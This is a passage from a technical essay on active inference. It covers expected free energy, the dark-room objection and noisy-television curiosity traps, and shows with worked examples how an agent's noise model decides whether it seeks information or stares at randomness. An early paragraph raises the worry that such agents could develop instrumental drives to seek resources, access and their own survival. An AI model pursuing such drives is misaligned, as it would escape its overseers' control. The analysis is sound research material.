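# Curiosity traps and instrumental drives from the information-seeking term in active inference

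## Expected free energy, the dark room and the noisy television

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act. It is part of the free energy principle, an account of brains and other self-organising systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. In this theory, an agent perceives by fitting a model of the world to its observations, and acts by choosing the course of action that scores best on a single quantity, expected free energy. Part of that score measures how well the expected outcomes match what the agent wants, and the rest measures how much the agent expects to learn. Such an agent will give up some of what it wants to find something out, even if nobody has told it that knowledge is useful.

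The information term in the score answers an old objection to the free energy principle, that an agent following it would sit in a dark room. But the term also raises two worries. The agent might get stuck in a curiosity trap, watching a source of noise that stays unpredictable even though there is nothing to learn from it. Or it might develop instrumental drives, seeking resources, access and its own survival as a means of getting information. How serious either worry is depends on what the information term measures and why it is in the score.

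### The agent and its model

An active inference agent starts with a generative model, which is a probabilistic description of how the world produces what the agent observes. For example, a rat might be in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left or right arm and a sign elsewhere that points to the correct side. The side with the food is a hidden state, because the rat has to infer it. The rat's observations are what it sees, smells and tastes. The model contains a guess about the starting state, probabilities for how states change when the rat acts, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. A policy is a sequence of actions the agent is considering, such as "go to the sign, then turn left".

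The agent's wants are encoded as prior preferences rather than as a separate reward signal. These preferences are a probability distribution $C(o)$ over observations in which wanted outcomes get high probability, so the rat "expects" food in roughly the sense in which it expects walls. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, admits that this looks odd at first, since someone born into poverty may rightly expect hardship without wanting it. But a designer who is free to choose the probabilities can make $\ln C(o)$ equal to the utility of each outcome, and then, as Gershman points out, the scheme is a notational variant of ordinary Bayesian decision theory. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (first posted in 2024), warn against confusing the preferences, which are a target, with the model's forecast of what the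 agent will observe. Some older papers write both with the same symbol.

Perception works by minimising variational free energy. Exact inference about hidden states is usually too expensive, so the agent keeps an approximate belief $q(s)$ and adjusts it to make the following quantity small:

$$F = E_{q(s)}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)] = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)] - \ln p(o).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Since the divergence cannot be negative, $F$ is never smaller than the surprise, and adjusting the belief to lower $F$ brings it closer to the exact Bayesian posterior. $F$ also equals complexity minus accuracy, where accuracy is how well the belief accounts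 for the observation and complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. For a given accuracy, free energy is therefore higher when the belief has moved further.

### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy scores beliefs about an observation that the agent already has. A plan concerns observations that have not arrived yet, so the agent must average over its own predictions of them. Friston and co-workers introduced expected free energy for this purpose in 2015. For a policy $\pi$ it is

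$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_{q(o|\pi)}[\ln C(o)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{E_{q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

A lower $G$ is better. Pragmatic value is high when the agent predicts outcomes that it prefers. Epistemic value, or state information gain, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about hidden states. It measures how much an observation would change the agent's belief about those states, averaged over the observations that the policy might bring, so it is zero if none of them would change that belief.

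A few lines of algebra give a second form of $G$. Bayes' rule implies that

$$\frac{q(s|o,\pi)}{q(s|\pi)} = \frac{q(o|s)}{q(o|\pi)},$$

so one can replace the ratio inside the epistemic term:

$$G(\pi) = -E[\ln C(o)] - E[\ln q(o|s)] + E[\ln q(o|\pi)].$$

The first and third terms together make a divergence, and the middle one is an average entropy:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[q(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

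Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. The two forms of expected free energy are equal, so seeking information and preferred outcomes is equivalent to avoiding risk and ambiguity.

Suppose the rat can look once, at a dark corner, the sign, or a screen of static that shows one of two patterns at random. It does not know where the food is, but it knows that the static is unrelated to the food's location. The rat could see five things: darkness, the sign pointing left, the sign pointing right, or either of the two patterns of static. It gives each a preference of 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.5 to food, which none of these looks will bring. All values are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

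| Where the rat looks | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Sign | −2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Static | −2.30 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

The sign is the best option because reading it settles a question with two equally likely answers, which is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The static is exactly as unpredictable as the sign but scores no better than the dark. Once the rat has read the sign, a second look has no epistemic value, so all three options score 2.30.

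So far the rat has known how its maze works and lacked only the position of the food. In a new maze it would not know how reliable the sign is either. Reliability is a parameter, one of the fixed quantities of the model, and when parameters are unknown the score gains a term. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Novelty, or parameter information gain, is how much the agent expects to learn about the parameters from its observations. They measure risk over hidden states, whereas the derivation above measured it over observations. Champion and colleagues show that the version over states is never smaller than the version over observations, and that the two can differ.

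### The dark room

The last column of the table contains the old objection that, if living things minimise surprise, they should look for a place where nothing ever happens and stay there. A surprise-minimising rat, for example, should go to a dark corner and stay until it starves.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that the free-energy principle faces a dilemma because surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to events. If the agent can have any model, then any behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the principle is true by definition. If the agent has no model beyond the raw frequencies of its sensations, the principle has content, but it implies that every creature will go to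 the nearest dark room.

Friston replies that creatures do not expect dark rooms. A dark room has low entropy in the sense that its sensory signals hardly vary, but the free energy principle concerns entropy relative to a model. Evolution has given most animals models in which light, food and movement are normal, so they find the dark surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models that predict darkness. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) argues that an animal with an inborn aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration would find a long stay in an empty room highly surprising, even if what it saw there was predictable.

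This avoids the prediction that animals should starve in the dark by moving the explanation into the agent's expectations, which did not satisfy Thornton. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium, all built to minimise surprise but each assigning probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, one does nothing, one wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and one recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four behaviours are consistent with minimising surprise. Friston answers that for any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection will favour it. The philosopher Clark doubts that the principle alone determines the niche or the timescale over which to take the average. I think Clark has the stronger argument, at least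 as far as prediction goes, because anyone trying to predict what a particular agent will do must still find out what it expects.

The reply also leaves out curiosity. In the toy case the rat is neutral between the dark, the sign and the static, so its preferences give it no reason to read the sign. Schwartenbeck and colleagues distinguish why an agent avoids an impoverished environment from why it actively looks for new states. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the dark room problem, but then gives the explanation based on expectations, that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might.

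The other reply appeals to epistemic value. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room objection in 2020, and Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered in *Curious Inferences* that an agent with a long horizon has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now to avoid surprise later. It will leave the dark room to explore and accept more prediction error for a while. The table gives a small example of this, in which the sign beats the dark by 0.69 and preferences play no part in the difference.

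This gives the agent a positive reason to leave, which the reply from expectations could not do for a neutral agent. But the reason lasts only while the agent believes it has something left to learn outside, and a strong enough preference for the dark can outweigh it. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent whose preferences favour transitions that its world model already predicts with confidence, which brings the dark room back even though the agent minimises expected free energy. The remedy is to make a scaling parameter positive, so that the agent picks actions that should improve its model. Epistemic value also does not account for everything that people do for stimulation. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail the examples of rollercoasters and poetry that Sun and Firestone had mentioned.

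### The noisy television

Curiosity also has a failure mode, which machine learning researchers encountered well before expected free energy existed. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller wherever its model of the world predicts badly, on the reasoning that bad predictions mark the places where a learner can still improve. He also recognized that some things stay unpredictable however long one studies them, and that a controller rewarded for error will seek those out too. He therefore proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. In later essays he describes both the dark and a screen full of white noise as boring.

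In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues replaced the screen with a television. They first trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them video games, and the agents often did surprisingly well. They then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some succeeded with enough training. "Noisy television" has since come to mean any endless source of unpredictable observations that teaches an agent nothing useful.

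At first the whole maze is unfamiliar, so the agent makes prediction errors everywhere. As it explores, its model improves and the error in the corridors falls towards zero. The error at the television does not fall, because no model can predict a random channel. The television therefore becomes relatively more attractive as the agent learns the rest of the maze.

One identity separates this agent from an active inference agent. The unpredictability of the next observation, as the agent itself sees it, has two sources:

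$$H[q(o|\pi)] = \text{state information gain} + \text{ambiguity}.$$

State information gain is reducible uncertainty. The rat is unsure what the sign will show because it is unsure where the food is, and looking at the sign resolves both. Ambiguity is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. An agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for the sum of the two. In the toy case, it is indifferent at first between the sign and the static, which each give a reward of 0.69. After one look at the sign, only the static still gives a reward, and it does so forever. Epistemic value counts only the reducible part, so for an active inference agent the static is worth no more than the dark. This assumes that the agent's model treats the static as noise in the observations, not as information about a hidden state.

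### Where the epistemic term comes from

Whether an agent of this kind has to be curious at all is a separate question. Seth and colleagues write that epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism", and supporters often count this as an advantage over methods that add a curiosity bonus by hand. Parr and Friston (2019) set out the usual argument, a *reductio ad absurdum*, in *Generalised free energy and active inference*. A creature's actions follow its beliefs about what it will do. If a free-energy-minimising creature did not believe that it would choose policies with low expected free energy, it would choose other policies, and so would not be a free-energy-minimising creature. Parr and Friston also offer an alternative, in which the agent treats future outcomes as hidden states and minimises one generalised free energy over past and future together.

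The *reductio* works only if there is one clear sense of "free energy in the future". Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, deny that expected free energy is the obvious candidate. All three are also authors of the reply by Seth and colleagues. They take the definition of variational free energy, keep its terms, and average over future observations. Writing $\tilde p(o,s)$ for a model biased towards the agent's preferences, they get what they call the free energy of the future, and set it beside expected free energy:

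$$\text{FEF} = E[\ln q(s|o) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)], \qquad G = E[\ln q(s|\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)].$$

The formulas differ only in that the free energy of the future contains the agent's belief after the observation, while expected free energy contains its belief before it. Subtracting expected free energy from the free energy of the future gives the expected information gain, so $G = \text{FEF} - \text{information gain}$. When Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into accuracy and complexity, information gain appears as a penalty. This is the complexity term of ordinary free energy applied to future observations, and an agent penalized for changing its beliefs will prefer not to learn. They conclude that the epistemic term in expected free energy is there "by construction".

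How strongly the free energy of the future discourages exploration depends on how one builds the biased model. If the preferences enter through the likelihood, the agent is penalized for information gain. If one uses the same biased model as expected free energy does, $\tilde p(o,s) = C(o)\,q(s|o)$, the beliefs cancel and only the negative of pragmatic value remains. The agent is then indifferent to information, so the rat in the toy case scores all three looks at 2.30.

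Gershman suggests instead that an agent that plans over many steps and cares only about reward will often gather information first, because it chooses better afterwards. The rat reads the sign because it wants the food. Information is valuable here only as a means to reward, so the objective doesn't need a separate term for it. Millidge and colleagues likewise suspect that a proper derivation of exploration would have to model connected time steps and learning itself. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, add that one can also interpret the information terms in such models as costs of processing information, and can interpret them as an exploration bonus only under certain conditions.

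Champion and colleagues later asked which definition of expected free energy the others could be derived from. The form with pragmatic and epistemic value follows from risk over observations plus ambiguity, as shown above, but they found no rigorous justification in the literature for starting there. Starting from risk over states plus ambiguity can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. The form with the information term is then only a lower bound on expected free energy, and lowering it does not necessarily lower the expected free energy itself.

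They also find that some preferences over observations have no matching preferences over states. Suppose a world has two states, and each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other state's observation 40% of the time. If a designer wants the first observation 80% of the time, the matching preferences would have to give the states probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible.

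*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) uses physics to derive expected free energy as expected value plus expected information gain. According to Champion and colleagues, the different forms of expected free energy coincide in this derivation when random fluctuations are vanishingly small and observations reveal the states almost perfectly. Ambiguity is then close to zero, so the result is not much help with the noisy television, a problem that arises from randomness.

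Nuijten and colleagues instead keep ordinary variational free energy as the only objective and add extra factors, called epistemic priors, to the generative model. One prior makes plans more probable when they keep many states within reach, another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations from which the agent learns about its parameters. With these priors, minimising variational free energy amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity cost. This is tidier, because one procedure covers both perception and planning, and the priors do produce information-seeking in the paper's maze experiments. But the theorem holds if the designer chooses those priors, so the designer is still building in the curiosity.

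The choice also affects how the agent responds to noise. Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, taken over states and observations together. It has a cleaner derivation and the same epistemic term, but they note that it also draws the agent towards states in which observations are hard to predict. With the biased model above, it amounts to expected free energy without the ambiguity penalty, which leaves only the risk column of the table. The sign and the static now tie at 1.61, ahead of the dark. After one look the sign returns to 2.30 while the static stays at 1.61, so this rat ends up in front of the television. The formula that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used in 2013 has the same property when applied to these observations, because it rewards varied outcomes whatever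 their source.

The rat behaves differently under different objectives that are all called free energy. Under one, it is indifferent to what it looks at; under another, it reads the sign and then loses interest; under a third, it watches static. No one has yet shown that the free energy principle determines which objective to use. A designer who picks expected free energy is choosing an agent that seeks information for its own sake, and is responsible for what the agent does to get it.

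## Where the agent's model places the noise

The rat ignored the static because its model treated the patterns as noise in what it sees, with no hidden state behind them to learn about. A designer could instead have modeled the pattern as a hidden state that changes at random from one moment to the next. Each time the rat looked, it would then learn which pattern the screen was showing, so it would keep looking.

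Whether noise counts as information depends on where the agent's model places it, because state information gain is the entropy of the expected observations minus the ambiguity. Noise unrelated to the hidden state adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out. If the hidden state itself is random and the agent can see it clearly, the randomness adds only to the entropy, so all of it counts as information.

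Aleatoric uncertainty can lie in either the environment's dynamics or the observation process, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) points out. State information gain filters out only noise in the observation process, because observing a random hidden state does change the agent's beliefs, and correctly. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual defence of the information term, that it helps with the "TV-problem" because it measures how an observation changes the agent's beliefs. This defence holds for noise in the observations but not for randomness in the hidden states.

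### One television, two models

Suppose an agent can either watch a television that shows one of eight pictures at random at each step, or go to a room that certainly has food. The numbers below are calculated from the formula, in bits.

Model A has one hidden state, "television on", and the random pictures are noise in the observations. The entropy of the expected observations is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The ambiguity is also 3 bits, because an agent that knows the television is on still can't predict which picture will come next. The information gain is $3 - 3 = 0$ bits.

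In Model B each picture is a separate hidden state. The television draws a new picture at every step, and the screen shows it exactly. The entropy of the expected observations is still 3 bits, but the ambiguity is now zero, so the agent gains 3 bits by looking. Each new draw returns the agent to eight equally likely possibilities, so it gains another 3 bits every time it looks, indefinitely.

Let $f$ be the preference probability of food and $c$ that of each picture. The food room offers no information, so the scores are

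$$G_{\text{food}} = -\log_2 f, \qquad G_{\text{TV, A}} = -\log_2 c, \qquad G_{\text{TV, B}} = -\log_2 c - 3.$$

Under Model A, the agent chooses food whenever it prefers food to any single picture, but under Model B it does so only if that preference is stronger than 8 to 1.

Experience can't settle which model is right, because both models give every sequence of pictures the same probability. Variational free energy doesn't separate them either. With exact inference it equals the surprise, which is 3 bits per picture for both models. Model A has no complexity and an accuracy of −3 bits, while Model B has 3 bits of complexity and perfect accuracy (0 bits). So an agent that learns its own model by minimising free energy has no reason to end up with Model A. Which model it learns will depend on the designer's earlier choices, such as how many hidden states the model can have and how much noise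 it allows in the observations.

A designer also cannot solve the problem by refusing to count information about states that change, because such information can be useful. When someone watches a moving animal, for example, each look is useful because the animal may have moved. Similarly, if the picture stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to one of the other seven, an agent that watches continuously gains about 0.75 bits per step under the corresponding version of Model B. Here the data favour Model B, since the last picture helps to predict the next one. The data cannot distinguish the models only when the pictures are pure noise, which is the case in which the choice of model matters for the trap.

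*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that the information in expected free energy has an aleatoric part that does not shrink with data. Learning the television's fixed parameters, such as how often each picture comes up, is a separate source of information that runs out.

The way agents usually plan makes the television harder to distinguish from a source worth reading. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that the usual sum over time steps forecasts the agent's beliefs "open-loop", without updating them on the observations the plan would bring. A plan to read the rat's sign ten times therefore scores one bit for each reading, although the second reading would give the rat no new information. That mistake disappears once the rat has read the sign and plans again.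 Under Model B, each new picture on the television really does bring 3 bits, so its score contains no such mistake for replanning to correct.

### Preferences for pictures and preferences for watching

The strength of the pull towards the television depends on what the designer intended when setting the preferences, so the figure of 8 to 1 does not by itself show that the pull is strong. Looking at risk and ambiguity makes this easier to see.

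Food and the television tie under Model B when $f = 8c$. If food and the eight pictures are the only possible outcomes, their preferences must add up to one, so $f + 8c = 1$. At the tie, food therefore has a preference of 1/2 and each picture has a preference of 1/16.

| Option | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
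| Television, Model A | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Television, Model B | −4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The risk is 1 bit in all three rows because the predicted probability is twice the preference in each case (1/8 and 1/16 for each picture, 1 and 1/2 for food). The models differ only in the television's ambiguity, which is 3 bits in Model A, where the pictures are treated as unpredictable, and 0 in Model B.

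At the tie, food holds half the preference probability and the eight pictures together hold the other half. In general, when there is no ambiguity, the television's score is its risk, $-\log_2(8c)$, where $8c$ is the total preference for the pictures. So the agent with Model B compares food with television-watching as a whole, while the agent with Model A compares food with a single picture.

Suppose a designer wants food to be "four times as good" as the television. If this means four times as good as any one picture, food gets probability 1/3 and each picture gets 1/12. The pictures together get 2/3, so under Model B the agent favors the television by 1 bit. If it means four times as good as watching television at all, food gets 4/5 and each picture gets 1/40, and under the same model the agent favors food by 2 bits. Only the first reading creates a curiosity trap, though a designer might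 use the same words for either.

The difference grows with the number of pixels. Twenty black-or-white pixels can make about a million pictures, and looking at them gives 20 bits of information. A designer who sets preferences picture by picture would have to prefer food over any one picture by about a million to one. If the designer instead fixes a total preference for television-watching and divides it among the pictures, nothing has to change, because the larger information gain and the smaller preference for each picture cancel out.

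*Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* gives the general reason. Information gain and the divergence from preferred outcomes both contain the entropy of the expected observations, so exploration and exploitation overlap instead of adding up. In the table, the variety of the pictures appears either as 3 bits of epistemic value or as lower risk, depending on how one groups the terms.

The cancellation requires preferences over everything the agent observes, which many implementations lack. Tschantz and colleagues put preferences only on a separate reward signal, because reinforcement learning tasks supply one. Suppose that signal registers food or no food, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent has no preferences over the pictures. The food room scores 0.32 bits. The television scores 2.32 for the missing food minus 3 for the information, or −0.68. The agent chooses the television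 because its score is lower, even though the designer preferred food to no food by 4 to 1. With the twenty-pixel screen, the gap would be much larger. I expect this is the more common cause of the trap, since a reward signal is easier to specify than a preference for every possible image.

The experiments in *Scaling active inference* don't run into this problem because Tschantz and colleagues leave out state information gain. The agent observes its environments fully, so the state is the observation, which is Model B by construction. Keeping the term would have rewarded every random event in the environment.

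### Places that are hard to read

Treating all randomness as observation noise, as Model A does, protects the agent from the television but can make it avoid places where observations are noisy, even when those places matter.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare the effect of minimising ambiguity to the "streetlight effect" in psychology, in which someone who loses their keys at night searches first under the streetlight because that is where they can see. They call this an observational bias but do not treat it as an objection. The bias can be sensible, since there is little use in searching where one cannot see, but the formula can take it too far.

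Suppose the keys have a 90% chance of being in a dark park and a 10% chance of being under a lamp. The agent is sure to see them if it looks under the lamp and they are there, but if they are in the park, a look there finds them only one time in five. Looking under the lamp gives an expected 0.47 bits of information about where the keys are, and looking in the park gives only 0.03 bits. The chance of finding the keys is 10% under the lamp and 18% in the park. An agent that weighs both the information and its preference for seeing the keys will look under the lamp first, unless it prefers seeing them to not seeing them by more than about 45 to 1.

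The error does little harm in this case. If the agent finds nothing under the lamp, it knows that the keys are in the park. Neither place then offers more information about their location, so even a slight preference for the keys will send it into the dark. The error does more harm when the readable place keeps offering something new. A control room, for example, might have two gauges. One shows a fresh coin toss at every step, without error. The other shows whether a tank is about to overflow, and is right three times out of four. If the agent's model treats the coin as a hidden state, the first gauge provides 1 bit at every step, while the second provides 0.19 bits when the agent has no idea about the tank. If information alone decides, the agent will watch the coin. Its preference against a flood does not help much if it plans open-loop, because it does not foresee that it could act on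 the reading. Both errors occur here, and penalising noisy observations more heavily would make the second one worse.

How an agent responds to a noisy place also depends on whether it knows how noisy the place is. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, separate exploring hidden states from exploring the parameters of the model. An agent exploring hidden states looks for observations with a clear meaning, as when a bird flies to a vantage point before it hunts. If the agent is certain that a risky option gives a reward half the time, that known ambiguity discourages it from choosing the option, depending on its attitude to risk. If it only suspects that the probability is a half, it can learn something by trying the option. So an agent may well explore a noisy place at first and begin to avoid it once it has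 learned how noisy it is.

Gershman considers an agent whose only preferences are its own forecasts of what it will observe. It minimises the entropy of those observations minus the information gain, so it favours observations that are both informative and predictable. This quantity equals the ambiguity, by the identity at the start of this section. The agent would avoid the television under Model A but be indifferent between the television and the food room under Model B. An agent that maximised information gain alone would be indifferent under Model A and choose the television under Model B.

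In one experiment, a neural-network agent showed what looks like an extreme form of avoidance. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, trained agents on dSprites, a task in which the agent moves a shape around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions, and only the agents that maximised reward solved the task. In one comparison, the two agents differed only in the epistemic term. The reward maximiser kept choosing left and right, and succeeded. The agent that minimised expected free energy was confident only about the effects of moving down, which suggests that it chose this action every time and learned little about the others.

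This failure came from how the agent approximated information gain, not from ambiguity avoidance as such. Its epistemic term favoured keeping the network's prediction of the next state as close as possible to its estimate after seeing the next image. An agent can achieve this by repeating whatever it already predicts well. True information gain rewards large changes of belief, so the approximation worked in nearly the opposite direction. A term labelled "epistemic" may therefore not make an agent curious. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formulation of epistemic value for deep networks is still an open question.

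### When every place is equally noisy

There is also a large class of models in which ambiguity can neither attract nor repel the agent. In a linear-Gaussian model the hidden state moves by a linear rule with Gaussian noise, and each observation is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Engineers have used such models for decades to track and steer vehicles and machines. For a single quantity such as position, let $\Sigma$ be the variance of the agent's forecast of the state and $R$ the variance of the sensor noise. In nats,

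$$\text{state information gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\Sigma}{R}\right), \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e R).$$

Neither formula includes the agent's expected position, so actions that change only that position all bring the same information.

Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that expected free energy then equals risk plus a constant. Minimising it amounts to KL control, in which the agent steers predicted outcomes towards preferred ones. The information term by itself depended on the kind of action. With additive actions, which push the state, small and large pushes both gave 1.386 nats, and only a less certain push gave more. With multiplicative actions, which scale the state, the information grew with the scale factor, from 0.70 nats at 0.1 to 9.21 nats at 100.

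Even when the information term varied, it did not make the agent explore when it used the full score. In one test, the state started at 1 in each of two dimensions, the goal was at 3, and the agent could multiply the state by 1, 2, 3 or 4. The information gain rose from 1.10 to 2.89 nats across the four actions, but the ambiguity was 2.84 nats for each, so risk alone decided the ranking. The agent multiplied by 2, which stops short of the goal, because multiplying by 3 would have reached the goal on average but with too much spread.

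Such agents can still favour noise. Because the ambiguity is constant, their choices depend only on risk, as the television's score did for the agent with Model B. Suppose two actions both land on the goal on average, one with a predicted variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4, and the preferred outcomes have a variance of 9. The risk is 0.65 nats for the precise action and 0.13 for the noisy one, so the agent chooses the noisy one. More noise keeps lowering the risk until the predicted variance matches the preferred variance. A loosely specified goal can therefore lead a KL control agent to choose random outcomes, even though KL control has no separate information-seeking term.

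The link to entropy is even more direct without the goal. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024) uses information gain to choose ultrasound measurements, and notes that maximising it is the same as maximising the entropy of the expected observations if their entropy given the state does not depend on the action. An agent that seeks information then makes the same choices as one that seeks surprise. The usual argument that information gain avoids the noisy television assumes that some observations are noisier than others and that the model represents this.

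Koudahl and colleagues illustrate the usual argument with a robot in an arena where strong winds push it around and disturb its sensor. An agent that maximises entropy goes to the windy areas, while one that maximises information gain "might correctly identify" that measurements there will stay noisy and head for calmer areas. The example works only if the agent models the wind as sensor noise.

Suppose the robot's forecast of its position and its sensor both have a variance of 1 in calm air, so a reading gives 0.35 nats of information. If the wind raises the sensor's variance to 8, a reading in the wind gives only 0.06 nats, and the robot avoids the wind. If the wind instead raises the variance of the robot's position to 8 while the sensor's stays at 1, a reading gives 1.10 nats, and the robot goes into the wind. The readings have a predicted variance of 9 in both windy cases. Wind that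 pushes a robot around is more naturally modeled as a disturbance of its position, and under that model the example supports the opposite conclusion.

The ambiguity stays constant regardless of how the state moves. Koudahl and colleagues note that their result also covers models that use a deep neural network for the dynamics, as long as the observations remain linear with fixed Gaussian noise. They conclude that agents with the full score show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances".

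*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Daniel Corva, July 2026) shows that a small change to the model restores the drive. Everything stays linear and Gaussian except that the sensor noise depends on where the agent is, as a camera's does when it moves from light into darkness. In the simplest example, the noise variance is $R(x) = 1 + x^2$ and the forecast has a variance of 2. Staying at 0 gives a noise variance of 1 and an information gain of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$ nats. Moving to 2 raises the noise variance to 5 and cuts the gain to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(7/5) \approx 0.17$ nats. With constant noise, both actions would give the same information gain.

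The theorem behind the example requires that the agent's actions can reach places with different noise. If the agent has a single sensor reading, epistemic value then always varies between policies. With several readings, there are finely tuned exceptions in which one channel gets sharper exactly as another gets noisier, leaving the total information unchanged. Corva connects the result to the "dual effect", an older idea in control engineering that a controller's actions change both the state and how well the controller will know it. By this account, designers who assume constant sensor noise for convenience have been switching off curiosity without noticing, because the epistemic term stays in the score but no longer varies between policies.

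Corva also tested the idea in a two-armed maze with two agents that differed only in their noise model. In the first agent's model, a cue in the maze became readable close up, while in the second's, the noise was the same everywhere. The cue lay in the arm that both agents initially favoured, so both went there. The first read the cue, learned that the reward was in the other arm, and crossed over, while the second stayed. Corva then moved the cue to a place the agents had no other reason to visit. Information favoured moving the first agent towards the cue by 1.72 nats, but its preferences favoured the goal by 4.49, so its first move was still towards the goal. It planned only one step ahead, so it could not count the cue's later value.

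The curiosity that returns in this way favors places where the sensor works well, so the streetlight effect returns too. In the example with $R(x) = 1 + x^2$, an agent with something important to find at 2 has an informational reason to stay at 0. The trap also remains possible, because the information gain still rises with the randomness of the state. Corva's agents know from the start how noisy each place is, and Corva leaves open whether an agent that has to learn this from data would become curious as a by-product.

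## Uncertainty that runs out and uncertainty that does not

If an agent has to learn how noisy each place is, it has a further reason to visit noisy places, because it also learns about the noise from each reading there. The amount of noise is a parameter of its model, so the agent expects to gain parameter information, or novelty. Unlike the hidden state behind the television in Model B, a parameter stays the same, so an agent that remembers what it has learned does not have to learn it again.

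### A limit on what there is to learn

Suppose the rat's sign is right either 60% or 90% of the time, and the rat does not know which. Call this reliability $\theta$. By the chain rule for information, the expected gains from successive looks add up to the uncertainty that they remove:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta; o_t \mid o_{1:t-1}) = H[\theta] - E\big[H[\theta \mid o_{1:T}]\big] \le H[\theta].$$

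Each term on the left is the expected gain from one look, given everything the rat has seen before. The right-hand side is the initial entropy minus the remaining uncertainty, which cannot be negative. If the two reliabilities are equally likely at first, the rat can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total, however long it looks. It can therefore expect at most 100 looks worth 0.01 bits or more. The total gain is also bounded for any other fixed parameter with finitely many values, so the attraction of looking must fade.

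Most parameters can take any value in a range, and for these the total information gain has no such ceiling. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. The first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias, the flip would still have an entropy of 0.72 bits on average, so the agent can expect to learn about 0.28 bits about the bias from it. After a large number $n$ of flips, the expected gain from the next one is about $0.72/n$ bits.

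| Flips already seen | Value of the next flip (bits) | Total gained so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 9.4 |

The total information gained grows without limit because the agent can always estimate a bias more precisely. But each further bit requires about three times as many new flips as the agent has already seen, since halving the error in its estimate takes four times as much data. An agent with no other interests would keep flipping forever, but if it prefers something else by even 1%, it will stop after fewer than 100 flips.

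The television's parameters behave the same way. Learning how often each of the eight pictures appears means learning seven independent quantities, so after $n$ pictures, another look gives about $5/n$ bits of information about them. After 500 pictures, that is down to 0.01 bits.

### How the software counts

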